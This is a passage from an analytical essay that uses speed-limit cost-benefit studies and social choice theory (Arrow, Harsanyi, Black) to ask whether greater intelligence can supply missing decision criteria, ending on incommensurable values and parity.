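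The table also shows when the weights don't affect the answer. The EPA's low and high values for a statistical life were $3.7 million and $8.9 million. Both are well above the break-even value of $2.0 million, so people whose values fall within that range should all reject the increase once they include the wider costs. If they include only fatal accidents, the break-even value of $5.1 million lies inside the range, and the answer again depends on the value they place on a life.

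Some items in the wider calculation are open to challenge. The estimates of effects on adult health come from other research and are uncertain, as van Benthem acknowledges. He also values each fetal death in the last third of pregnancy as highly as the death of an adult, and we cannot tell whether that is right by measuring air pollution. The calculation leaves out the pleasure of driving fast, which some drivers would want to include.

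Van Benthem concluded that the best limit was slightly below 55 miles per hour. His data showed how costs and benefits changed from 55 upwards, so he had to infer what would happen below that speed. Cars have also become cleaner since 1987, so raising a limit from 55 to 65 would now cause much less pollution than it did then.

### The same roads, a different verdict

In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone compared states that raised the speed limit in 1987 with states that didn't. They found that raising the limit increased speeds by about 2.5 miles per hour and fatality rates by about 35 per cent. The states that raised it saved about 125,000 hours of travel time for each life lost. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

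After adjusting for inflation and the number of people in each car, van Benthem puts their figure at $3.28 million, and their separate estimates for California and Oregon are higher. By those estimates, the 1987 increases benefited society, which he denies. Yet when he counts only fatal accidents, as they did, his results are similar to theirs. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from which effects they count.

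The two studies also work in opposite directions. Ashenfelter and Greenstone assume that states raised the limit because the time saved was worth more to them than the lives lost, and from this they estimate an upper bound on the value those states placed on a life. Because that value is inferred from the states' decision, it can't also be evidence that the decision was right. Van Benthem starts with a standard value of life and uses it to judge whether the states chose well.

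Their measurements help with the question that divided the committee in 1984. At about 1.7 people per car, 125,000 hours becomes roughly 212,000 hours of people's time per life lost, while the committee had expected 850,000. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the committee considered all rural interstates and limits of either 60 or 65, but the gap is large.

Someone who considers only deaths and time, and uses USDOT's current weight of about 628,000 hours per death, would have supported a higher limit based on the committee's forecast but opposed it based on the later measurements. The same is true of anyone whose weight is between 212,000 and 850,000 hours. But someone who counts a death as 100,000 hours would favour the higher limit on either figure, and someone who counts it as a million hours would oppose it on either.

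### When the calculation gives an unwelcome answer

Two changes help to explain why Elvik's later Norwegian estimates, which counted only motor traffic, never fell below 60 km/h. One was factual. On roads with a 50 km/h limit, the cost of injuries per kilometre driven fell by nearly 65 per cent between 1993–2000 and 2010–2015. The other was in the weights given to time and lives. Between 1999 and 2013, the official value of an hour in a car rose from 82 to 235 kroner, while the value of preventing a death rose from about 20 million to 35 million. Relative to time, the value of preventing a death therefore fell, from the equivalent of about 246,000 hours of car travel to about 150,000.

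Elvik partly separated these causes for roads with a limit of 90. Putting the old injury costs back into the new calculation lowers the optimum from 100 to 90, which is still above the 2002 estimate of 80. Changes in other costs, including the value of time, must explain at least some of the remaining difference.

The results conflicted with the government's goal of reducing road deaths. If traffic on a 30 km/h street sped up to 60, the injury cost per kilometre would rise almost fivefold, but 60 would still have the lowest total cost. Taken literally, the estimates implied that Norway had too few road deaths and injuries. Elvik responded with the wider calculation that includes walking and cycling.

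This can reasonably be seen as correcting an omission. The aim was to minimise the total cost to society, which includes a pedestrian's fear of traffic as much as a driver's lost minute. The earlier estimates already included noise, which affects people who aren't driving, so it was hard to justify leaving out pedestrians. The wider calculation also didn't guarantee the answer Elvik wanted. He combined two volumes of walking and cycling with two assumptions about how readily people change how they travel, and the lower limit passed in only one of the four cases. That case assumed 900 pedestrians a day, although the Swedish studies he drew on typically found 200 to 300 along a street.

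There is also evidence that Elvik changed the criterion to suit the answer. He writes that when estimates conflict with political objectives, analysts should ask whether a new perspective could be consistent with those objectives. In the 1980s and 1990s, the same motor-traffic calculations usually favoured lower limits, and people treated them as a case for road safety. The search for missing effects began in earnest when the calculations started to favour higher limits. An analyst who looks for omissions only after an unwelcome result will tend to get welcome results, even if every omission is real.

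Including pedestrians and cyclists seems right if the criterion is total cost to society. A government whose political objective is fewer deaths, even at a higher total cost, is using a different criterion, and adding items to the cost calculation doesn't change that. An analyst could guard against a biased search by listing the effects to include before calculating anything, then using the same list for fast and slow roads.

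### New Zealand's higher limits

New Zealand's government has introduced a rule that aims to raise many speed limits or reverse earlier cuts. *What is an optimal speed limit?* (2025) describes the rationale as economic efficiency, and ministers have said that moving people and freight faster will help growth and productivity. Several transport specialists reply that many of the higher limits fail an economic test.

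*Modelling an Optimal Speed Limit* (Koorey, 2025) summarises Max Cameron's 2012 calculations of the best speeds for rural state highways, which he later updated with newer official values. On highways where nothing separates the two directions of traffic, the best speed was below 80 km/h. Even four-lane motorways barely justified speeds above 100 km/h.

Koorey's firm also compared four rural and four urban plans for the Nelson and Tasman districts, using the transport agency's standard money values. Three of the four rural plans did well, and several produced benefits more than five times their costs. The weakest rural plan largely resembled the plan to return many rural roads to 100 km/h under the new rule.

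None of the urban plans passed. Koorey then pointed to benefits that are harder to measure, including more walking and cycling, cleaner air and less noise. Elvik did much the same, and Koorey's step is open to the same suspicion, but the rural results don't depend on it.

Part of the dispute is about how many deaths and serious injuries the lower limits prevent. Standard formulas predicted smaller reductions than Koorey expected from earlier cases in New Zealand, so a separate analysis used those cases to assume that rural deaths and serious injuries would fall by 20 to 30 per cent. An assessment by the engineering firm WSP supports large effects. Welch, in *Evidence shows higher speed limits don’t make financial sense*, reports that WSP found nearly 27 fewer deaths and serious injuries a year on roads with reduced limits, and crash savings generally 2 to 10 times the cost of lost time. On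 the highway from Blenheim to Nelson, deaths and serious injuries fell by 82 per cent, compared with a predicted 22 per cent.

Results for single roads can overstate the effect of a lower limit. If officials lower the limit after a few unusually bad years, crashes will probably fall somewhat even if the new limit does nothing. Comparing each road with similar roads that had an equally bad record but kept their old limit would help to separate the limit's effect from the fall that would have happened anyway.

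The government could also define economic efficiency as output. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure the output lost when someone dies. A minister who cares only about output could therefore accept every crash figure and still reject the specialists' conclusion. But this criterion is narrower than the one the transport agency's own method uses, and the minister would need to defend it.

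Speed limit policy is moving in more than one direction. The Otago Daily Times article *Speed limits to be lowered on seven Canterbury state highways* reports cuts on the South Island. The newspaper also reported that in July 2026 the transport agency proposed changes on six short stretches of highway in Otago and Southland because of safety concerns.

### Where better evidence would help

Evidence is more likely to settle the New Zealand dispute over rural roads than the others, provided both sides accept total cost as the criterion. As limits go back up, researchers can compare crashes and travel times on those roads with those on similar roads whose limits stay low. If deaths rise as much as WSP's results suggest, the economic case for the increases will be very weak. If deaths hardly change, the specialists will have to reconsider their view.

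In towns, the most useful evidence would be counts of people walking and cycling before and after a limit changes. In Elvik's example, the benefits of a limit of 30 exceed its costs only if pedestrians and cyclists make up more than about 20 per cent of traffic and the number of cars falls by more than about 15 per cent. Researchers can measure both, and can also improve estimates of how pollution affects adults living near fast roads. Those effects made up about 35 per cent of the costs in van Benthem's main calculation.

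It is harder to decide whether very short delays matter. Koorey calculates that a 16-minute trip between the council offices in Richmond and Nelson would take 4 to 19 seconds longer under the urban plans, and calls the overall increases in travel time negligible. The American committee likewise cited research suggesting that most commuters ignore losses of 2 to 4 minutes. Surveys and experiments can show whether people notice such delays, but someone still has to decide whether unnoticed seconds should count when they add up to many hours over thousands of trips. The same rule has to apply to time saved, so if a 19-second delay doesn't matter, the government can't count a 19-second saving as a benefit of a higher limit.

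## Can the missing criterion be found in what people want?

Whether drivers notice a 19-second delay and how much they mind it are questions of fact. This suggests a reply to premise 2, the claim that practical questions often leave the objective unstated. A question may omit the criterion, but the people who ask it and the people who will live with the answer have wants. An intelligent enough adviser could find out what they want, much as a researcher finds out how many cars crash at 100 km/h. If so, greater intelligence can supply the objective as well as the means.

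### When one person asks

The reply works well for one person with a clear purpose. A driver with a bleeding child who asks for the best route to the hospital wants the fastest one. A cyclist in no hurry who asks the same question may care more about avoiding lorries. Neither states a criterion, but a sensible listener can usually work it out.

Suppose that of every 1,000 travellers who ask at a petrol station for the best road to the coast, 900 want the fastest road and 100 want the prettiest. One traveller mentions having the whole afternoon free. If half of those who want the prettiest road would mention this, but only one in twenty of those who want the fastest, the remark would come from 50 travellers in the first group and 45 in the second. For the listener, the chance that this traveller wants the prettiest road has risen from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. That is close to even,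 so it is easiest to ask.

An adviser can infer weights in a similar way. Someone who paid a $6 toll to save 20 minutes, but on another day refused to pay $12 for the same saving, seems to value an hour at between $18 and $36. The adviser can therefore recommend a road that saves an hour for $10, but would need to see more choices before deciding about one that saves ten minutes for $5, which works out at $30 an hour.

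Sometimes a person has no existing weighting for an adviser to find. A patient choosing between a treatment that adds months of life and one that spares them pain may never have compared the two. An adviser can explain what each treatment is like and help the patient form a preference, but that preference then results partly from the advice. This hardly matters for everyday questions, where premise 2 is weak because the objective exists, though unstated, and a clever listener can find it.

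### What people will pay

Economists use much the same method to find how much weight whole populations give, on average, to things like time and safety. They estimate the value of time from people's choices between a quick, expensive trip and a slow, cheap one. They often estimate the value of a statistical life by comparing wages. If a job pays $800 a year more than an otherwise similar job and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year, the workers who take it are accepting $800 for that risk, which implies a value of $8 million. Economists also ask people directly, in surveys, what they would pay for a safer car or road.

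*Road Safety and Willingness to Pay* (Andersson, 2018) describes weaknesses in both methods. Surveys are flexible, but the wording can influence the answers, and people may exaggerate to get a result they want or give little thought to money they will never have to pay. Real choices avoid some of these problems, but the analyst has to know which alternatives people had. For example, a worker who took a dangerous job because no other was available hasn't shown that $800 was enough.

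Andersson, Hammitt and colleagues (2013) note in *Willingness to Pay and Sensitivity to Time Framing* that many studies have found that the values people give in surveys depend on the survey's design, so they may not reflect people's true preferences. People may have a settled value that the surveys measure badly, in which case a better survey would help. Or they may have no settled value until someone asks, in which case even a more intelligent surveyor would have no more accurate value to discover.

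Income causes a different problem, because willingness to pay depends on what people can afford. Suppose two people would each give up 1 per cent of a year's income to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. One earns $20,000 and would pay $200, which implies a value of $2 million for a statistical life. The other earns $100,000 and would pay $1,000, which implies $10 million. If their neighbourhoods have equally dangerous roads and the council can afford only one crash barrier, these values favour putting it in the richer neighbourhood. Income affects the value of time in the same way.

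*Paradoxes of rationality in road safety policy* (2013) describes this tendency to favour the rich, which arises when analysts don't adjust for the fact that a dollar matters more to a poor person. It adds that the usual measures of willingness to pay don't show how strong a preference is. It considers one remedy, valuing changes in risk at a fixed price per unit. USDOT does something similar by using one figure for every death prevented.

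However, people in the poorer neighbourhood might prefer a clinic to an expensive barrier, so a planner who values their safety at $10 million could give them something they would gladly have sold. That is a good reason to ask how they would spend the money, but it doesn't tell the council how much money each neighbourhood should get. Using one value for everybody treats people's lives as equally important, which is an attractive principle, but it doesn't come from measuring what people would pay.

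### When drivers misjudge the time they save

To infer what people want from their choices, an observer has to know what they believed when they chose. Someone who pays a toll expecting to save 20 minutes, and saves only 5, hasn't shown that 5 minutes is worth the toll. Drivers tend to underestimate the time they save by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate the time they save by speeding up from a high one, an error psychologists call the *time-saving bias*.

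If a driver covers D kilometres at V₂ km/h instead of V₁, the time saved in hours is

D × (1/V₁ − 1/V₂)

*Exploring the time-saving bias* (Peer, 2010) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ola Svenson asked people which of two road improvements would cut average journey times more. They preferred a plan that raised the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h to one that raised it from 30 to 40, though the second saves more time. Svenson also fitted a formula to people's intuitive estimates of the minutes saved. It is roughly D × (V₂ − V₁)/V₂, where D is the distance, V₁ the starting speed and V₂ the new speed, and it gives too little weight to the starting speed.

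| Change of speed over 10 km | Time actually saved | Time saved according to Svenson's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 km/h | 5.0 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 70 to 110 km/h | 3.1 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 100 to 110 km/h | 33 seconds | 55 seconds |

The errors are often smaller than this. Peer asked 79 drivers about vehicles speeding up from low speeds. The drivers underestimated the saving by 8 per cent for a truck starting at 40 km/h and by 24 per cent for a tractor starting at 10 km/h. They overestimated it by 16 per cent for a cheetah starting at 50 km/h and running only 100 metres, which the bias doesn't predict.

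Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, tested whether the error goes away when people are driving. Twelve drivers in a simulator covered 8.5 kilometres at 30 km/h, then tried to repeat the trip fast enough to save exactly three minutes. They needed to average about 36 km/h, but they averaged 45.5 and saved more than six minutes. On a 28.3-kilometre trip that began at 100 km/h, they needed about 121 but averaged 113.5 and saved only 2.2 minutes. In both cases they thought they had saved a little over three minutes. The sample was small, but the result agrees with larger questionnaire studies.

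These errors affect the weights an analyst would infer. Take a driver who speeds up from 100 to 110 km/h on a 10-kilometre trip and considers the time saved just worth 30 cents in extra fuel and risk. An analyst who divides 30 cents by the 33 seconds actually saved gets a value of time of $33 an hour. If the driver expected to save 55 seconds, the right figure is about $20. A speed limit based on the higher figure would be too high by the driver's own standards.

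### Whose version of the driver's preferences?

Errors like these support the argument in Elvik's 2010 restatement of the case for speed limits. Drivers may be subjectively rational, in that they do what they think is best, but Elvik argues that their choices can't show what is best for society unless they are also "objectively" rational. He reviewed studies of which effects of speed drivers consider, whether they judge those effects correctly and how they coordinate their speed with other drivers. He concluded that their choices are not objectively rational and that speed limits are therefore needed.

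This is a strong objection to the 85th-percentile rule, but it is less clear what "objectively rational" requires. *A theoretical perspective on road safety communication campaigns* (2016) says it can at least mean having correct beliefs based on scientific evidence. It also lists failures of rationality that drivers would readily admit once someone pointed them out, such as making mistakes without noticing or overrating their own skill. In a Danish trial it describes, a voice in the car told drivers when they were over the limit. They could still speed, but did so less, so some of them had probably been speeding unintentionally. Correcting errors like these requires no standard other than the truth and the driver's own aims.

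Drink-driving is a harder case. For someone who has been drinking, driving home can look like the best choice in the short run, since other transport costs more and takes longer, and the car would still have to be collected the next day. Once sober, the same person may be ashamed of having driven. An adviser who wants to follow the driver's preferences has to decide whether to follow the evening's or the morning's. Nearly everyone would choose the morning's, because the driver is then thinking clearly and taking other people into account. These are good reasons, but they are reasons for giving some of a person's preferences more authority than others. (Some philosophers would go further and count only what people would want after unlimited, fully informed reflection.)

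A driver who knows all the risks and simply enjoys speed may still be objectively rational, if that means having true beliefs. The 2016 paper also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster on a stronger sense of "rational", in which a person's decisions make their life go better by criteria such as health, longevity or income. The driver may fail that standard, but it counts longevity whether or not the driver cares about it.

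Accurate beliefs would not remove the harm to other people either. The National Academies give three reasons for regulating speed and consider the first the strongest: drivers impose risks and costs on others, lack information, and misjudge how speed affects crashes. A perfectly informed driver could still choose a speed that is bad for everyone else, as van Benthem's comparison of private and social costs showed. Germany may be a partial exception. *Why are highway speed limits really justified?* finds that high fuel taxes already make most German drivers bear much of the cost that their speed imposes on others, and so bases the case for a limit more on drivers' lack of rationality.

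People can also disagree about whether a preference should count at all. Drivers who break the speed limit save time, which is as real a benefit to them as it is to anyone else. Elvik argued in 2006 that a cost-benefit analysis should leave out what people gain by breaking traffic laws, but he relied on ethical theories from outside economics. *Standing in cost-benefit analysis of road safety measures* (2013) argues for the same exclusion from within economics. A survey could measure exactly how much speeders value the time they save, but the analyst would still have to decide whether to include it.

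### Five residents and one road

Even if an adviser has dealt with all these problems and knows what everybody wants, people still want different things. *Anyone for Higher Speed Limits?* (Martinsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2003) reports a Swedish survey in which people with newer, bigger and faster cars preferred higher limits, as did those who thought they drove better than average. Elderly people preferred lower ones. Since newer cars are also safer, the limits people want can rise as technology improves.

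Five residents of one street might want speed limits of 30, 30, 50, 80 and 110 km/h. The most popular limit is 30, the median is 50 and the mean is 60. Each is the best answer to a slightly different question. The median minimises the total distance between the limit and what people want (130 km/h at a limit of 50, against 140 at 60). The mean minimises the total of the squared distances (4,800 at 60, against 5,300 at 50), so it gives more weight to people whose preferred limit is far from the one chosen.

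Using the mean also gives residents a reason to exaggerate. If the resident who wants 80 asks for 180 instead, the mean rises from 60 to 80. The median stays at 50, and no resident can move it closer to their own favourite by lying.

The median has another attractive property, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are *single-peaked*, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along one scale and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. On this street, 50 beats 30 because the residents who want 50, 80 and 110 prefer it, and it beats 80 because the median resident and the two who want lower limits prefer it. More generally, the median voter and everyone below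 form a majority against any higher limit, and the median voter and everyone above form a majority against any lower one.

Single-peaked preferences also ensure that majority votes between pairs of options give a consistent ranking, rather than a cycle in which 30 beats 50, 50 beats 80 and 80 beats 30. For this, the residents only need to agree that the choice is a matter of more or less speed. A resident who wanted either 30 for a quiet street or 80 for a fast road with fences and footbridges, and thought 50 combined the faults of both, would not have single-peaked preferences.

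Black's theorem identifies the limit that would win a vote. Whether it is the best limit depends on whether majority preference is the right criterion. The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it would stay at 50 even if the two residents who want 30 had small children and the others hardly cared.

### Three packages and no winner

Councils seldom vote on a number alone. Suppose that the choice is between three packages, each with a limit, a method of enforcement and a source of money:

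| Package | Limit | Enforcement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 km/h | Speed cameras | Residents, through a local tax |
| Medium | 50 km/h | Police patrols | Bus passengers, through cuts to the service |
| Fast | 80 km/h | None, but a fence and a footbridge | Drivers, through a toll |

Three groups of equal size will vote. Parents care most about safety, so they rank the packages slow, medium, fast. Commuters dislike the toll but dislike driving at 30 even more, so their ranking is medium, fast, slow. Pensioners who don't drive want to avoid the tax but care most about keeping their buses, so their ranking is fast, slow, medium.

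Parents and pensioners prefer slow to medium, parents and commuters prefer medium to fast, and commuters and pensioners prefer fast to slow. Each package therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority has no favourite. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785. It can happen here because the three groups don't judge the packages on a single shared scale. With three options and single-peaked preferences, nobody would rank the middle option last, but each of these packages comes last for one of the groups.

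If the council votes on two packages first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so an official who sets the order of voting can choose the result. No voter has made a mistake, and knowing the voters' rankings more precisely wouldn't help.

Requiring a larger majority helps in some cases. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's result doesn't extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which no rival could win 64 per cent of the votes against the mean voter's favourite. But in this town, for each package there is another that two thirds of the voters prefer, so every package could still be defeated under a 64 per cent rule.

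### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might just be a bad method. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is more general. He asked which procedures could turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group and meet some modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in the form that is now standard:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
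- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking places it higher.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever anyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if nobody changes how they rank two particular options, the group ranking of those two doesn't change either.

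If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails social ordering, as the three packages show. The Borda count fails independence. With three options, it gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose three residents rank three limits in the order 30, 50, 80, and two rank them 50, 80, 30. The limit of 50 wins by seven points to six. If the last two residents had ranked them 50, 30, 80, the limit of 30 would have won by eight points to seven, even though every resident would still have ranked 30 and 50 in the same order. So those two residents have a reason to put 30 last whether or not they like it least.

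Arrow's theorem has been proved, so no amount of intelligence will find a procedure that meets all five conditions. An intelligent adviser could still help a town decide which condition to give up, and sometimes that is easy. If everybody's preferences are single-peaked, the town doesn't need a procedure that works for every possible combination of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, even when they still disagree about which option is best. In other cases, the decision is about values, and Arrow described the conditions as value judgments.

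Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem matters. Some follow the political scientist William Riker, who took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others say that nobody should expect a procedure to meet all five conditions. The second view seems more reasonable, at least for speed limits, because a town can choose a decent limit without a procedure that works for every imaginable set of preferences. But the theorem does count against the idea that "what the people want" is already there for an adviser to discover, because the adviser also needs a rule for combining what different people want.

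Rankings leave out information that most people would consider important. The encyclopedia gives the example of taking some money from Peter, who is very rich, and giving it to Paul, who is desperately poor. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If their fortunes were swapped but the money still went from Peter to Paul, their preferences would be the same, so a rule based only on their rankings has to treat both transfers alike.

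### Adding up utilities

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi instead considered preferences between gambles, which show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. If someone is indifferent between a limit of 50 for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 30 and a 40 per cent chance of 80, then 50 is six tenths of the way up that person's scale from 80 to 30.

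Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between gambles obey the usual axioms of decision theory, so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. He assumed that society's preferences obey the same axioms, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that society's objective function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

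W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Roughly, this is because society's utility can depend only on the utilities of its members. For society and for each member, the utility of a fifty-fifty gamble is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, and only a sum with fixed weights keeps these averages consistent. If society must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

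The theorem gives the form of the objective function but not the weights. Suppose Ana likes 30 best and 80 least, and Ben is the opposite. Scoring each person's favourite as 1 and their least favourite as 0 gives:

| Limit | Ana | Ben | Total with equal weights | Total if Ana counts double | Total if Ben counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 km/h | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
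| 80 km/h | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The best limit is 50 with equal weights, 30 if Ana counts double and 80 if Ben does. The effect of equal weights depends on the scales, so they aren't a neutral choice. Scoring Ana from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 would describe the same choices between gambles but give her ten times the influence. Scoring both people from 0 to 1 means assuming that going from the worst limit to the best matters as much to Ana as to Ben. Ana may be afraid for her children while Ben just wants to be home for the football, but their gambles can't show this, because each person's gambles compare only that person's own outcomes.

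Harsanyi thought that people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in each other's position, which everyone does to some extent. Few people doubt that a broken leg is worse for one person than a late dinner is for another. If well-being is a real quantity, a more intelligent adviser might measure it much better than we can, and that would be a serious point in favour of the reply to premise 2. The adviser would still need a reason to give everyone's well-being equal weight. Some also object to adding up well-being at all. The economist Peter Diamond argued that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin may be fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but the weighted sum treats the two methods as equally good.

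Some computer scientists hope to avoid writing down an objective function by having a machine learn one from people's choices. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks that Arrow's theorem may not apply to such systems, since they might be able to compare one person's preferences with another's. He is more worried about theorems in which several principles that most people accept for comparing populations of different sizes contradict each other. He argues that if the machine has to rank every outcome, learning won't remove the contradictions, because they will also appear in its human supervisors' choices.

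### Knowing the facts and wanting different things

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama once heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that machines as intelligent as people would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but many have reasons not to support one. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap, sell it at extortionate prices and are ready to use violence against anyone who interferes.

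All of these people may understand the plan, and it is easy to find out what they want. Fukuyama says a superintelligent machine might understand such problems but would have no way of overcoming them. That seems too pessimistic about some of these problems, because an intelligent planner could invent better options. The city might retrain the workers, dig up one street at a time and borrow against future savings. Suppose the new system is worth $100 million to households and costs $60 million to build, while the workers would lose $10 million and the shopkeepers $5 million. The city could then compensate the workers and shopkeepers in full and still leave households $25 million better off.

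Now suppose the gangs would lose $30 million. If the planner counts their losses like everyone else's, the total falls to minus $5 million and the city should keep its old pipes. Most people would refuse to count profits from extortion, and they would be right. But the planner can't find a reason to leave those profits out by measuring how much the gangs want to keep them.

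## What if the criteria cannot be put on one scale?

A planner who has decided whose losses count may still not know how many hours of travel one serious injury is worth, and there may be no correct number. But planners can often narrow the choice, and sometimes settle it, without such a number.

### Four policies and a redesigned road

Suppose a council is considering four policies for a road. The figures are invented.

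| Policy | Serious injuries per year | Hours of travel per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 120,000 |
| B | 7 | 95,000 |
| C | 10 | 88,000 |
| D | 8 | 110,000 |

B causes fewer injuries than D and takes less time, so the council can drop D however many hours an injury counts for. A, B and C are on the Pareto frontier. Choosing A over B prevents three injuries and adds 25,000 hours, or about 8,333 hours per injury prevented. Choosing B over C prevents three injuries and adds 7,000 hours, or about 2,333 hours per injury prevented. A is therefore optimal if an injury counts for more than about 8,333 hours, C if it counts for fewer than about 2,333, and B in between. If one councillor counts an injury as 3,000 hours and another counts it as 8,000, both will prefer B despite their disagreement.

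An engineer then redesigns the road. The new policy, E, causes 4 injuries and takes 88,000 hours. It matches A on injuries, matches C on time and beats B on both. The engineer's intelligence has ended the dispute by producing an option that everyone can agree on without changing their mind about what an injury is worth.

The dispute returns if E costs more to build. Suppose E costs $1 million a year more than A. The extra 32,000 hours it saves then cost $31.25 each. At USDOT's figure of $21.80 an hour, A is better than E, however much an injury counts, but someone who values an hour at $40 would prefer E. Adding cost as a criterion can even make D impossible to rule out, because if D is the cheapest of the five, no other policy is at least as good on every criterion.

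### Values with no common unit

People pay money to save time, so researchers can estimate an exchange rate between dollars and hours. It is much less clear what the rate between liberty and loyalty would be. *The Specification Trap* argues that if Isaiah Berlin is right that such values have no common measure, an objective function must either give them arbitrary weights or leave some out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a more personal example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone offers a married person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, Raz argues, because refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being capable of it. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since that would mean people who choose money are acting against reason. Ruth Chang objects that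 Raz's account makes the lack of a common measure depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

A choice can be easy even when the options can't be measured in a common unit. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that we have no unit for measuring how much an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement clearly adds more. Showing that there may be no best option therefore requires a pair of options that people can't rank as better, worse or equal.

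### The small-improvement argument

Raz gave the example of a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either.

Several philosophers have used this pattern of reasoning, which Chang calls the small-improvement argument. In one of her versions, a person tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and judges only how good they taste:

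1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
4. So the plain pie and the sorbet aren't equally tasty. If they were, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet, which contradicts premise 3.
5. So the pie is not better than, worse than or equal to the sorbet in taste.

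Premise 2 is easy to establish, because the cook can keep adding cream until the difference is obvious. Premises 1 and 3 are more open to challenge, because a critic can say that the person has missed a small difference. Chang uses taste because people have a special authority over what tastes better to them, which makes a missed difference less likely. The argument also fails if the three premises don't all concern the same thing, for example if the person starts to think about health halfway through.

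A planner can make the same judgments about roads. Suppose the planner thinks an injury counts for somewhere between 6,000 and 10,000 hours but can't be more exact. A is better at 10,000 hours and B is better at 6,000, so the planner ranks neither above the other. Cutting 1,000 hours from A would improve it but not put it ahead of B, because each injury prevented would still take 8,000 hours, which is within the range. Cutting 8,000 hours would make A better than B at every weight in the range. The planner can also rule out C, because it is worse than B throughout the range.

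### What a more intelligent judge would find

The planner may simply not know the correct weight. It could be 7,412 hours, for example, and nobody has worked it out. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue that of any two things with a height, one is at least as tall as the other, and that the same holds for every comparative in ordinary language, including "tastier" and "better". If they are right, at least one of the first three premises above must be false, though it may be impossible to say which. Chang finds this much precision hard to believe. It would mean, for instance, that there is always a fact about whether one more dollar of salary makes a career in banking better than one in interior design.

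Another possibility is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. There may be many acceptable ways to make "better" precise, each giving a different weight to an injury. John Broome defends this explanation in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022). He now accepts that a principle he once used to argue for it has counterexamples, and he relies more on what happens when someone makes several choices in a row.

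Chang's own explanation is *parity*. She thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. The pie and the sorbet are similarly tasty but delicious in very different ways, so the difference between them is real but favours neither. She supports this with an example about the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a long line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step along the line shouldn't make comparison impossible, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

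This looks like the old puzzle about a heap of sand. If removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning goes wrong in a similar way because "comparable", like "heap", is vague.

Finally, two options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are neither equal nor on a par. Chang denies that this is true of ordinary hard choices, such as choosing a career. She thinks that people make these choices rationally, and that nobody can choose rationally between incomparable options.

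| Explanation | How A and B compare | What greater intelligence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal | The true ranking, unless nobody can know it |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | A clear view of the borderline, and a warning about inconsistent choices |
| Parity | Neither is better and they aren't equal | The knowledge that they are on a par |
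| Incomparability | They don't compare | The knowledge that there is no ranking |

Broome and Chang disagree about choices made over time. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student first turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but he could have taken the safer route.

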